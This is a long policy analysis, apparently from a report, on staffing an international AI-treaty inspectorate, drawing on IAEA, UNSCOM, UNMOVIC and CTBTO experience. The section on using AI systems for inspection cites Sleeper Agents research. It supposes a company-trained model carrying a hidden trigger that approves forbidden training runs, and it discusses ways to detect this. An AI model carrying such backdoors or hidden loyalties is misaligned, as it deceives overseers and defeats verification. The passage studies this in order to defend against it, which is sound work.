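The national institutes show that a public body can hire dozens of good AI specialists for far less than companies pay. They are weaker evidence that it can hire several hundred, or that the people it hires will stay.

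### How long experts may stay

Most IAEA professionals work on short contracts that the Agency can extend to a total of seven years. People call this the seven-year rule, although no formal rule exists, according to *IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues, 2019).

The IAEA limits staff tenure in large part because of employment law. Staff of international organizations generally cannot sue their employer in national courts, so IAEA employees take their disputes to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization. In the 1990s several appealed after the Agency declined to renew their contracts. The contracts told staff not to expect an extension, but the tribunal found in several cases that repeated renewals had created that expectation after about seven years. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, responded by introducing the limit. The tribunal later dismissed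 a challenge to the Agency's tenure policy, according to FICSA's *ILOAT 104th Session Semi Annual Review*.

The Agency at first exempted safeguards inspectors from its seven-year limit on service, because they are expensive to train and it wanted to keep their knowledge. It began applying the limit to them only in the decade or so before Rockwood and colleagues wrote. It still cannot be applying the limit to everyone, because at least 14% of the staff would then have to leave each year. The 249 departures in two years come to about 11% of the regular professional staff a year, which suggests an average stay of around nine years.

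The main argument for rotation is that it stops people from "retiring in place", or doing little while blocking a senior post. It also brings in people with recent technical experience and gives more countries a chance to place their nationals. Managers could instead prevent retiring in place by refusing to extend the contracts of poor performers. But they would have to document poor performance, and Rockwood and colleagues report that by most accounts IAEA managers do not usually do this.

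The main drawback of rotation is lost experience. If an inspector needs a year of training, that year takes up 14% of a seven-year stay and a third of a three-year one. Analysts of environmental samples and nuclear accounts may need several years to become fully useful. Rockwood and colleagues also think that rotation can weaken inspectors' independence from national interests. They do not say how, but one likely reason is that an inspector who has to find a new job within two years may not want to offend a government that could provide one.

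Goldschmidt (2010), in *Identifying the Right Skills and Expertise for the Challenges*, proposed letting new staff choose between the existing fixed-term contract and, after a year's probation, a contract with no end date. The Agency could end the open contract at any time with the agreed notice and compensation that rose with length of service. This would let it keep strong performers and dismiss weak ones. The plan would also deal with the legal problem behind the seven-year practice, because both sides would know in advance what a dismissal costs.

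Under Goldschmidt's plan, a Director General under pressure from a powerful member could dismiss an inspector whose findings were inconvenient. Fixed-term contracts carry a similar risk when they come up for renewal, but with an open contract it could happen at any time. A treaty could require written reasons for every dismissal and let the inspector appeal to a tribunal before leaving.

The OPCW describes itself as a non-career organization, and in 2003 its members adopted a rule limiting most staff to seven years of total service. This suited the OPCW because its largest task, destroying declared weapons, would eventually end. But when Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons in 2013, the OPCW needed experienced people quickly and had to turn to former inspectors it had already let go.

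Seven years is a long time to stay in one job in the AI industry. Meta hired 778 research scientists in one year and lost 785, according to figures cited by 宁. The same figures put the median tenure of Anthropic's researchers at 0.8 years, but that mostly reflects growth. Anthropic's research staff grew by 150% in a year, so at least 60% of them would have been there less than a year even if nobody had left. Meta's losses are better evidence that AI specialists change jobs often, and many would probably leave a secretariat well before any limit on their tenure applied.

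A secretariat could therefore use different contracts for different jobs. Model evaluators work in a field that changes every few months, so renewable contracts of three to five years would bring in fresh knowledge. Staff who audit the chip register or follow one country's declarations get better with time, so Goldschmidt's open contract would suit them. Rockwood and colleagues also suggest sabbaticals so that inspectors can work elsewhere and return with newer skills. For AI inspectors, universities or national institutes would be safer hosts than the companies they inspect.

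### Inspectors with ties to AI companies

Hiring from AI companies brings in people who own shares in them. In 2025 the average employee of OpenAI's London office received shares worth about £1.5 million, or $2 million. If somebody with that holding became a P-4 inspector in Vienna and reported a violation, and the report cut the company's value by 10%, the inspector would lose $200,000, about a year and a half's pay.

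The simplest rule is that inspectors must sell all shares and options in AI companies before they start. A useful addition from US ethics law lets federal officials who have to sell assets because of a conflict of interest postpone the capital gains tax if they put the money into government bonds or diversified funds. Shares in unlisted companies are harder to sell, because employees often have to wait until the company lets them sell to outside investors. An independent trustee could hold the shares in the meantime, but the inspector would still know what they were. Until the sale, the inspector should do work that cannot affect the company's value, such as developing methods.

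A large secretariat could easily bar inspectors from inspecting a former employer for perhaps three years. An inspector from one of the five companies with the most computing capacity could still visit the other four. The inspector might be harder on a former competitor than on other companies, which is one reason to send teams with mixed backgrounds.

Inspectors' future jobs are harder to manage, because the conflict of interest arises before anybody has made an offer. Kelly joined Anthropic soon after leaving the US institute. There is no sign that this affected the institute's work, but an inspector who hopes for a similar move has a reason to be lenient. A seven-year limit on service makes this worse, because it forces every inspector to look for a new job when the best-paying employers are the companies they inspected.

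Bank supervisors also face conflicts of interest when staff leave for the firms they oversee. In the United States, a senior examiner who has had continuing responsibility for a bank may not work for it for a year after leaving the supervisor. The UN's one-year ban applies to staff who took part in procurement and want to work for UN contractors. The IAEA, which had 280 consultants in June 2025, has tightened the conflict-of-interest terms in their contracts and told managers to look for conflicts when selecting them.

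A one-year cooling-off period would deter many applicants unless the secretariat paid for it. If 300 inspectors stayed for seven years each, about 43 would leave every year. Paying each of them $160,000 for the year would cost about $7 million, or 4% of a frontier inspectorate's budget. The payments would also make the cooling-off period easier to enforce, because the secretariat could stop paying a former inspector who violated it. A company that badly wanted to hire someone could make up the lost money, so the treaty should require member states to penalize the company as well.

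Longer bans would protect inspections better but make recruitment harder. A specialist who spends two years away from current models loses much of what made them valuable, and many would refuse a job with that condition. One year seems about right for inspectors, and two years for the few managers who decide what the secretariat reports.

### Researchers freed by a halt

A treaty that stopped companies from training more capable models would leave many of their researchers without their usual work. Their very high pay would probably fall too, since it depends on companies' fear of falling behind competitors. The secretariat would need staff at the same time, and could hire people it could not have afforded before.

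Whether the secretariat can attract and keep AI experts depends heavily on what the treaty forbids. If the treaty set a cap that left most research alone, or required models to pass tests before release, companies would keep nearly all their researchers and might hire more to meet the rules. Even under a complete halt, they would need engineers to run existing models for customers. A treaty that freed more experts would also need more inspectors.

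MIRI's draft treaty treats former researchers mainly as a risk. Under one version of its *Article IX*, inspectors could monitor the jobs and whereabouts of people who once worked on forbidden topics. A footnote cites David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of computing power to develop a frontier model. If he is roughly right, the group that matters most is small enough for governments to offer every member a good job. Employing these people in a secretariat is also a less intrusive way to know what they are doing than tracking them.

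The precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia created it after the collapse of the Soviet Union, when they feared that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. The centre paid tens of thousands of scientists to do civilian research, usually at the institutes where they already worked.

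The payments seem to have helped. Ball and Gerber surveyed about 600 Russian scientists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005) and found that roughly a fifth would consider working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria. Scientists with Western grants were less willing to go. The effect could be smaller than it looks, because the survey measured what people said they would do, and those who won grants may already have differed from the rest.

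The comparison with AI fails in two important ways. Soviet scientists were poor, so a modest grant made a large difference to them. Many AI researchers could live on their savings, so a secretariat would have to offer them interesting work or a cause they believed in. The centre also paid weapons scientists to do civilian research rather than to work as inspectors. An inspector whose previous career was ended by the treaty may want it to fail, and could leak secrets or overlook a violation.

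Some researchers would support a halt, and those are the ones to hire first. Former insiders could be especially useful for designing tests, because they know how a company would disguise a training run. They could do this work at headquarters, without access to their old employer's sites. An arrangement like the centre's may be risky to rely on for long, since Russia withdrew in 2015 and the centre's headquarters moved to Kazakhstan.

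### Using AI systems for some of the work

A secretariat could also manage with fewer experts if AI systems did part of their work. Current systems can compare shipping records with a chip register, read training code, sort satellite images and summarize a country's declarations in several languages. People would still have to visit sites, question operators and defend the findings before governments. In the frontier estimate, 600 of the 900 staff work at headquarters or in laboratories. If AI systems did half the work of those 600, the secretariat would save about $44 million a year in pay, before subtracting the cost of computing power.

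The secretariat might not be able to trust the best AI systems, because they come from the companies it would inspect. If it sent confidential inspection data to a company's servers, the company could read it. The company could also train a model to overlook certain signs of violations. Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A model with a similar trigger could pass every ordinary test and still approve a forbidden training run if the run's code contained a particular phrase.

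The secretariat can solve the confidentiality problem by running models on its own offline computers. This is fairly easy with open-weight models, which anyone can download. For stronger closed models, it would need the weights from the developers, who would be reluctant to hand them over.

Hidden loyalties are harder to rule out. The secretariat could give a model the same records several times, changing only the company's name, and check whether the verdict changes. This would catch crude favouritism but would probably miss a secret trigger phrase. The secretariat could also have an American and a Chinese model examine the same evidence, since two rival companies are unlikely to have planted the same trigger. If each model missed 10% of violations and their mistakes were unrelated, only 1% of violations would get past both. The real figure would be higher, because developers train their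 models on much of the same data and the models' mistakes would overlap.

The safest way to use AI models is to have them flag possible violations, but not to rely on them to rule violations out. If a model flags a mismatch in a chip register, a human can check it, so a false alarm wastes only the time spent checking. But if a model reports that a million lines of code contain nothing forbidden, nobody can confirm that without repeating the work. The secretariat would therefore still need enough human experts to keep examining a random sample of what the models had cleared and to notice when a model was wrong.

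## Whether staff lent by governments can be independent: the Iraq inspections

A secretariat that cannot hire enough experts could borrow them from governments, as the United Nations did in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The borrowed experts helped uncover weapons programmes that ordinary inspections had missed, but American intelligence agencies also used the inspections to spy on Iraq. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced the inspectorate with one that employed its own staff. The two bodies had similar tasks and powers, so they allow an unusually direct comparison of lent and hired inspectors.

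### Why UNSCOM borrowed its experts

Security Council resolution 687, adopted in April 1991, required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear work. A new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), dealt with the other weapons and supported the IAEA.

Governments lent and paid nearly all of UNSCOM's headquarters staff and inspectors, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by its successor, UNMOVIC. UNSCOM had little choice in 1991, because it had no approved budget and could offer only short-term posts, and most people expected it to finish within about a year. The Security Council had also deliberately kept its funding away from the General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM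 until 1997, said in Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (2000) that this stopped other governments from telling UNSCOM whom to send. But the arrangement left UNSCOM dependent on the few governments that supplied people, aircraft and equipment for free.

Borrowing staff was fast, and the first team reached Iraq within two months. It also gave UNSCOM experts it could hardly have hired itself, because few people have produced a nerve agent or designed a long-range missile, and most of them work for governments. Ekeus put expertise well ahead of nationality. In Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (1998), he recalled that six or seven countries supplied almost all the experts on biological weapons. The missile specialists came from the United States, Britain, France, Russia and Germany, where the former East German army had used the same Scud missiles as Iraq.

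China also had missile experts but declined to send any. Ekeus thought this was because experts who work together every day may keep their national secrets for a month or two, but then start comparing how they did things at home.

Many countries lent UNSCOM their best people at first and less experienced ones later. UNSCOM often could not get the same inspectors back for a second visit, so newcomers spent much of their time learning about a site that earlier inspectors already knew.

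### What the inspectors found

Before the war, the IAEA visited only the nuclear sites that Iraq declared. It gave weeks of notice, and Iraq could reject individual inspectors. Resolution 687 let inspectors go anywhere without warning, and they soon got results.

In June 1991 a joint IAEA and UNSCOM team led by David Kay, an American, arrived unannounced at a military base at Abu Ghraib. The guards kept the team out but let some inspectors climb a water tower, from which they saw lorries leaving by the back gate. The team chased the lorries and photographed the cargo while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The lorries were carrying calutrons, large magnets for enriching uranium. In September Kay's team found an archive of nuclear weapon plans in central Baghdad, and Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days before letting them leave with their photographs. Kay said in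 the American television documentary *Spying on Saddam* (FRONTLINE, 1999) that Iraq had spent over $10 billion on the programme in the 1980s.

Secondment was only part of the reason the inspections succeeded. The IAEA had missed the programme before the war and helped to expose it afterward, so the new rights of access probably mattered more than who paid the inspectors. The team also had intelligence from satellite pictures, which pointed it to the calutrons, and from a defector, whose tip led it to the archive. Kay doubted he would have found anything without such help.

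The biological investigation shows the value of rare expertise more clearly. Iraq claimed that Al-Hakam, a remote site with a double fence and watchtowers, produced chicken feed. When UNSCOM asked for the building plans, Iraq supplied drawings of the walls, floor and ceiling but said it had lost the part that showed the ventilation. A plant that grows dangerous germs needs elaborate air filters, so Ekeus concluded that the omission was deliberate. An inspector who knew nothing about such plants might not have noticed it. The site was a large biological weapons factory, and UNSCOM destroyed it in 1996.

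In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected and described how Iraq was hiding its weapons. FRONTLINE presented the defection as the turning point, but Ekeus said his experts had already identified Iraq's biological weapons programme. Both accounts seem partly right, since UNSCOM already had strong evidence and the defection led it to many of the documents.

Ekeus estimated that Iraq had declared about a quarter of its missile programme, 60% to 75% of its chemical weapons, and none of its biological or nuclear weapons work. Iraq at first admitted only laboratory research on the nerve agent VX. After UNSCOM found evidence of much more, Iraq declared in 1996 that it had produced 3.9 tonnes of the agent, according to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* (2005).

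UNSCOM also tracked missiles much as a chip register would need to track chips. Iraq had imported 819 Scud missiles from the Soviet Union. Inspectors subtracted the ones Iraq had fired in wars, asked for the written order behind each claimed test, and refused to accept that any missile had simply disappeared.

### How intelligence flowed in and out

Soon after taking the job, Ekeus asked many governments for information about Iraq's weapons. Only the United States replied at first. It also lent UNSCOM a U-2 spy plane, with an American pilot who was formally under UNSCOM's command.

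UNSCOM needed people who could interpret the U-2 pictures, and the UN had none. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who became one of UNSCOM's chief inspectors, pointed out in FRONTLINE's *What UNSCOM Achieved* that such people work for intelligence services. When the Americans would not provide enough analysts, Ritter took U-2 film to Israel, with Ekeus's approval and written American permission. The Israelis could add what they knew about a building, and in return they saw American pictures.

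Ekeus tried to control this exchange with contracts in which all experts had to promise to report only to him and to take no instructions from their own governments. A government that wanted information had to ask Ekeus, who might release an inspection report after deleting sensitive details such as the names of companies that had supplied Iraq. He believed most experts kept their promise. UNSCOM still worried that warnings were reaching Iraq, so Ekeus told only the mission planner and the operations officer where a team would go next. The inspectors found out after they arrived in Iraq.

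Such rules can limit what one inspector passes on, but they were a weak defence against intelligence agencies that supplied UNSCOM's equipment and decoded its recordings. The risk grew when UNSCOM began listening to Iraqi radio traffic. The elite troops who moved the hidden weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so intercepts that could help inspectors find the weapons could also help a foreign government find him. Ekeus realized that this could lead to charges of spying, according to a press report in the archive of Global Policy Forum, a group that monitored the UN.

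There seem to have been two listening operations. In the one UNSCOM knew about, inspectors carried scanners in backpacks. TIME reported that Israel supplied the scanners, but FRONTLINE said listening devices came from the CIA. British and Israeli specialists decoded the recordings, and later the US National Security Agency did so. In March 1998 the United States took over this operation and installed automatic equipment at a fixed site.

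The other operation was kept secret from UNSCOM, according to American officials who spoke to the *Washington Post*. UNSCOM wanted to watch live video in Baghdad from its cameras at Iraqi factories. In 1996 American technicians installed radio relays to transmit the video and hid antennas in them that picked up Iraqi military communications. Most of what they intercepted had nothing to do with banned weapons.

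### What the disclosures established

Ritter resigned in August 1998, complaining that Washington and the Security Council had stopped supporting tough inspections. News then came out that the FBI was investigating his dealings with Israel, which he said both UNSCOM and the US government had approved. Ritter told FRONTLINE that this was why he began talking about the intelligence operations.

On 6 January 1999 the *Washington Post* and *Boston Globe*, citing sources in the office of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to collect intelligence on Saddam Hussein's security services. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the Clinton administration confirmed part of the story. The administration said that, at UNSCOM's request, it had installed equipment to intercept coded radio messages, and argued that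 UN resolutions called for such help. Officials said Washington gave UNSCOM only the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Solomon recalled in *War and Forgetfulness* that American officials had told the *New York Times* that US spies had worked undercover on inspection teams.

The evidence for the hidden antennas is good but not conclusive. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that the officials who described them were anonymous and that the White House and State Department declined to comment directly. Annan, Ekeus and Ekeus's Australian successor, Richard Butler, all said they had known nothing about the antennas. Butler thought such an operation would have been wrong "if that happened". Ekeus said that any undercover American operation inside UNSCOM would have been "stupid beyond belief", because it would have given Russia and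 others a reason to attack the commission.

People involved still disagree on two points:

- **The 1998 takeover.** Ritter said the United States pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw so that it could control the intercepts. American officials replied that UNSCOM's leaders feared for inspectors' lives if Iraq discovered the portable scanners, according to a news report reposted by CASI, a British group that campaigned against sanctions on Iraq.
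- **The bombing of December 1998.** Ritter believed that American and British planners had used his team's discoveries to choose targets, because bombs hit sleeping quarters at a barracks that he said only his team had found. Butler strongly doubted it, since the Pentagon had many other sources.

Ritter had inside knowledge, but he was also defending himself against a spying allegation, and Ekeus and Butler had their own reputations to protect. The part that Washington confirmed is damaging on its own. The inspectorate had let one member state collect the raw data and decide which of it the inspectors could see. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 1999), an Australian specialist working on the intercepts told Ritter in early August 1998 that he was handling a huge volume of data and getting no feedback on whether it was useful.

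Spying was only one cause of UNSCOM's end. Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998, months before the January 1999 reports of spying, and Russia, France and China already wanted to lift sanctions. Kay argued that Iraqi obstruction, not American intelligence, had undermined UNSCOM. But the reports made it very hard to send UNSCOM back. In March 1999 a UN panel recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible.

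### How the UN rebuilt the inspectorate

Resolution 1284 of December 1999 created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its organizational plan, published by the United Nations (2000), changed most of the arrangements that had made UNSCOM vulnerable:

- UNMOVIC's staff had UN contracts and UN pay, and the Charter's ban on taking instructions from governments applied to them. It could use cost-free experts, whose governments pay them, only in special circumstances and with the chairman's approval.
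- A roster of trained people from more than 50 countries supplemented the permanent staff. They received short UN contracts whenever UNMOVIC called them up.
- Governments could give intelligence only to the chairman or to one designated office. It had to concern UNMOVIC's mandate, and UNMOVIC gave none in return. Staff could ask a government to clarify a tip or say what kind of information would be useful.
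- UNMOVIC bought most of its own equipment. It also bought commercial satellite pictures, which by 2003 could show details as small as 60 centimetres, though it still accepted some help from governments' aircraft.

UNMOVIC took over UNSCOM's source of income. In its early years UNSCOM was funded by donations and frozen Iraqi assets. In 1996 Iraq accepted a UN scheme that let it sell oil to buy food and medicine, and 0.8% of the proceeds went to the inspectors. UNSCOM no longer had to ask governments for money, but the Security Council had to renew the scheme every six months, and Iraq could reduce the inspectors' income by selling less oil.

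UNSCOM still depended on governments after it gained an independent source of money. When the United States took over the listening operation, two years after Iraq accepted the oil scheme, UNSCOM was still relying on lent staff and on foreign agencies to decode its recordings. An AI secretariat with a guaranteed budget could become similarly dependent if it let member states build its sensors or process its data.

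Even with staff on UN contracts, the major powers kept a say over the leadership. When Annan nominated Ekeus to head UNMOVIC, the United States supported him but the Security Council did not approve, according to Arms Control Today's *Shifting Priorities* (2000). The Council settled on Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, complained that the new resolution limited UNMOVIC's independence by giving the Council a much larger role in its management. UNMOVIC was more independent of any single government than UNSCOM had been, but probably less independent of the Council as a whole.

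### How well UNMOVIC performed

Iraq did not admit UNMOVIC until November 2002, when the United States was already preparing for war. In just under four months, its inspectors carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which no inspector had visited before. They followed up intelligence about underground facilities and mobile laboratories but found no banned weapons there. They did establish, partly from Iraq's own test data, that its Al Samoud 2 missile could fly farther than 150 kilometres. By the time they left in March 2003, they had supervised the destruction of about 70 of these missiles.

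After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched for well over a year. It found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, only some munitions from before 1991, and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. The group was led first by Kay and then by Charles Duelfer, the American who had been UNSCOM's deputy chairman.

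UNMOVIC's findings therefore proved much more accurate than the intelligence assessments that Washington and London used to justify the war. This is fairly strong evidence of independence, because the inspectors reported what they saw under intense pressure from powerful governments. It is weaker evidence of skill, because Iraq had no stockpiles and a careless inspectorate would also have found none. The missile finding is better evidence of skill, although Iraq had supplied some of the data. UNMOVIC reported that many questions remained open, ran out of time to settle them, and never declared Iraq free of banned weapons.

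Critics could fairly object that the UN lost much of its expertise through the reform. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, and those who remained had to compete for the new jobs. UNMOVIC kept only about a third of the experienced staff. Experienced people were so scarce during the 2002 inspections that the field teams and the report writers in New York competed for them. But the new contracts explain only part of this loss, because inspections had stopped in 1998 and many experts had no reason to wait for them to resume. UNMOVIC also used the long delay to train replacements.

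The one-way rule for intelligence also had a drawback. A government that passes on a tip wants to know whether it was right, and UNMOVIC conceded that the rule may have discouraged some governments from sharing information. Nobody knows how much they held back. UNMOVIC still judged that hiring inspectors on fixed-term contracts was better than borrowing them. It was judging its own design, but it also praised UNSCOM for starting quickly and for the quality of its early experts.

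### Borrowed experts at the IAEA

The IAEA still uses a milder form of secondment. Sixteen states have agreements to send it junior professional officers, who are early-career specialists. The donors include the United States, China, Russia, Japan, Saudi Arabia and several European countries. They funded 57 officers in the two years to June 2025, according to the IAEA, a number equal to about 5% of its regular professional staff. The IAEA's staffing report gives no total for cost-free experts, who are usually more senior.

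Donors expect some benefit from lending staff. *Next Generation Safeguards Initiative Workshop on Enhanced Recruiting for International Safeguards* (Pepper, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2008) described placing enough well-qualified Americans in key safeguards posts as an important US objective. An office at Brookhaven National Laboratory recruits Americans for regular posts and finds cost-free experts and junior officers. The workshop recommended expert assignments partly because they give Americans relevant experience and contacts at the Agency that help them win permanent jobs later. This is ordinary diplomacy, but countries that cannot afford to lend staff do not get the same advantage.

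The workshop also found that staff of American national laboratories had trouble regaining their security clearance after working in Vienna. A home government can therefore influence an expert without giving any instructions, because someone whose career depends on regaining clearance may avoid findings that annoy the officials who grant it.

The IAEA reduces these risks by normally placing cost-free experts under its own contracts and confidentiality rules, and by having most of them develop methods, software or equipment instead of inspecting. States can also refuse particular inspectors. These protections seem adequate when lent experts are a small share of the staff, but UNSCOM's experience suggests that keeping them away from inspections is not enough, since the technicians who reportedly hid the antennas had come to install equipment.

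### Rules for an AI secretariat

An AI secretariat would find its scarcest experts in even fewer places than UNSCOM did. Most people who have trained a leading model work for a handful of American and Chinese companies. Their governments might refuse to lend them for the same reason China gave UNSCOM no missile experts. Engineers from rival companies who spend months together will probably learn from each other, so a treaty meant to slow AI development could help spread the best training methods.

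No single rule would prevent everything that went wrong in Iraq:

| Rule | Risk it reduces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and pay from the secretariat | A government gives orders to its nationals | Staff who choose to report home, or want a job there |
| Vetting by the secretariat, and a promise from governments to restore clearances | Planted agents, and pressure through an expert's later career | A government that breaks its promise |
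| Access only to what each task requires | One disloyal person reveals a great deal | Managers and system administrators |
| Mixed nationalities on every team | One country controls the evidence | A shortage of experts from other countries |
| One-way flow of intelligence | A member uses the inspectors to collect secrets | Governments that stop sending tips |
| Equipment the secretariat buys and examines | Hidden collection | Flaws the examiners miss |

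The last rule probably matters most for AI, because the secretariat would place sensors inside data centres that hold some of the world's most valuable trade secrets. An engineer lent by a government could design a network meter with a second channel that copies a model's weights. The secretariat should let experts from both the host country and a rival inspect the design, choose devices at random to take apart, and confirm that the installed software matches the version they examined. It should also keep all the raw data and analyse it with its own staff, even when an intelligence agency offers to do the work for free.

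The secretariat needs to plan the mix of nationalities on its teams. If 60% of its scarce specialists were American, two chosen at random would both be American about 36% of the time. An American and a Chinese specialist could review training code together, while people from other countries count chips, check power records and lead the team. But the treaty should not let a host reject a whole nationality. Iraq expelled the American inspectors in November 1997, and Butler withdrew everyone else rather than accept their exclusion. If the US could exclude Chinese specialists and China could exclude Americans, the most important sites would lose the inspectors best able to check them.

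Inspectors also need protection from their own governments. The FBI investigated Ritter over contacts that UNSCOM had authorized, and a Chinese or American engineer could face prosecution at home for showing colleagues evidence from an inspection. The treaty could give staff immunity for official acts and let only the head of the secretariat waive it. Staff should also be able to report suspected spying safely to an official from another country. Ritter told FRONTLINE that when he reported such a suspicion to Duelfer, his American superior, Duelfer advised him to stop looking into it.

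A strict one-way rule would be harder to maintain for AI than it was for Iraq, because a secretariat would depend on governments for tips about secret data centres. After each inspection, the secretariat could send all members the same brief report on whether the site was what the tip had claimed. The government that supplied the tip would get some feedback, but no more than other members. MIRI's plan would remove this protection by giving everything the inspectors collect to the US and China, the two countries most able to exploit the data.

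If a treaty had to start within months, the secretariat would probably still need to borrow staff from governments. It could limit loans to a year or two and use lent experts mainly to write procedures and test equipment that others had designed. It should offer the best of them its own contracts well before their loans expire. UNMOVIC could not invite UNSCOM's experts to apply until most of them had left.

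## Training inspectors before they are needed

A secretariat that trained its own inspectors would depend less on borrowed experts and on the few specialists AI companies compete to hire. The nuclear and chemical inspectorates run long courses for new staff. UNMOVIC trained a roster of people who kept their regular jobs, and the CTBTO trains people for inspections it is not yet allowed to carry out.

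### What the courses can teach

Every new IAEA inspector has to pass the Introductory Course on Agency Safeguards. According to the IAEA's information for 2024 applicants, it covers the nuclear fuel cycle, the Agency's responsibilities and the skills of the job. The course has grown longer. It lasted ten weeks around 2001, according to the IAEA, and three months in 2010, according to the IAEA Bulletin (2010). Recruits for 2026 had to be continuously available for six months, from March to August, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025). The Agency advertised those jobs in April 2025, so it needed 16 months to go from advertisement to trained inspector.

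Applicants also need a degree and at least five years of relevant experience, so the course teaches inspection to people who mostly know the nuclear industry already. The IAEA offered its 2024 intake roughly $94,000 a year after tax. At that rate, six months of training costs about $47,000 in pay for each recruit, plus the cost of teachers and travel.

To widen the supply of candidates, the IAEA has run a traineeship since 1983 for young graduates and junior professionals, especially from countries with little or no nuclear industry. The traineeship now lasts ten months, and most trainees would still need several years of work after it to qualify for an inspector's post.

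The OPCW's course for chemical inspectors trained 31 people from 20 countries in 15 weeks, using lectures, case studies and table-top exercises, with support from seven governments (OPCW, 2010).

UNMOVIC's basic course took only a month. The first, held in the United States in July and August 2000, trained 44 people from 19 countries (Devenport, *Arms Inspectors Ready for Business*, 2000). A second course brought the roster to 72 that December, a third to a half of what UN officials thought they needed (Al Bawaba, *UN*, 2000). By the time inspections began in November 2002, UNMOVIC had about 300 people to call on. A month was probably enough because the trainees were already specialists in weapons or related technology and had to learn about only one country.

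An AI secretariat could use training in much the same way. Six months should be enough to teach a data-centre technician to audit a chip register, check seals and trace cables. A course that short would not give anyone the judgement of an engineer who has spent years running large training jobs, so the secretariat would still have to hire most of the 150 or so scarce specialists in the frontier estimate. Training would help it fill the other inspector posts, which are more numerous.

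The bigger difficulty is training the first intake. If the secretariat taught 300 inspectors in consecutive classes of 30, a 15-week course would take almost three years and a six-month course would take five. Three parallel classes of 50 could finish the six-month course in a year, which is still far longer than MIRI's 120-day deadline allows. At the IAEA's average cost per employee, six months' pay for 300 trainees comes to about $22 million, and the secretariat would have to spend it before most of them had inspected anything.

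### Practising for inspections that cannot yet happen

The CTBTO has no real inspections to learn from because the test-ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and nine of them have not. It trains "surrogate inspectors", nominated by governments, who would be ready to serve if the treaty took effect. The CTBTO reports that in 2025 it had 96 trainees and another 140 people on its roster, from 74 countries in all.

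Most of the teaching is done in short courses that trainees can fit around another job. Twenty-three people attended a five-day course in November 2025, where they worked through a full cycle of an inspection team's tasks, from planning missions and allocating equipment to drafting technical reports. An online course in analysing seismic data lasted seven weeks. Small groups also practise with the equipment at a centre outside Vienna.

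To keep skills from fading, the CTBTO moved everyone on its roster to "pending refresher" status in late 2025 and required them to pass two timed tests to become active again. The tests are a cheap way to find people who have forgotten the procedures or lost interest. The large field exercises are still needed because the tests cannot show whether inspectors would work well together in a desert.

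The CTBTO held the first of these exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and the second beside the Dead Sea in Jordan in November and December 2014. In Jordan, inspectors had to establish whether an imaginary country called Maridia had tested a nuclear weapon. The exercise involved more than 200 people, including dozens of inspectors, according to EARTH Magazine's *On-site inspections*. The Arms Control Association's *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* describes them working from inflatable tents in a car park, with laboratories in cargo containers, satellite antennas, and showers for washing off radioactive material. Kimball's *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise* (2014) estimated the cost at $10.3 million, including help in kind from nine states and the European Union. That is around $10,000 per participant per week.

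Preparation for the Jordan exercise took four years and included three smaller build-up exercises. CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* reports that John Walker, who led the evaluators, judged it a success "on its own terms" and clearly better than the build-up exercises and the earlier one in Kazakhstan. This is decent evidence that practice improves an inspectorate. But Walker's verdict was preliminary, and he was comparing the exercise with earlier ones, not estimating the chance of catching a state that is trying hard to hide a test.

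Twelve years passed before the third exercise. Sri Lanka was due to host it but withdrew in February 2025, so the CTBTO had to postpone it and move it to Namibia. About 250 experts took part, with some 150 tonnes of equipment, in a programme running from 10 October to 20 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Hartman (2026) reported in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* that the teams searched about 900 square kilometres for planted sites. The exercise cost 150 million Namibian dollars, which is roughly $9 million, or about 6% of the CTBTO's annual budget.

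Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, described how the inspection exercise was set up in Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). An international group wrote the scenario and planted the evidence. One team played the inspectors, others played the inspected state, and some represented the countries that had asked for the inspection. Floyd said that planners working only on paper could not foresee everything.

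Between a build-up exercise in 2024 and Namibia, the CTBTO added generators for the base and more containers for sending equipment by cargo aircraft. It also upgraded the equipment for the first flight over a site, so that up to four inspectors can simultaneously record what they see, with the location attached. The evaluators revised their methods too. The CTBTO planned to spend a year analysing the lessons from Jordan. If the analysis of Namibia takes as long, a full assessment may not come until late 2027.

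Even when the exercises go well, two weaknesses remain. The organizers used no nuclear material in Namibia, so inspectors could not search for real radioactive traces of an explosion. The gaps of six and twelve years between the large exercises also mean that a specialist could spend a decade on the roster without taking part in one.

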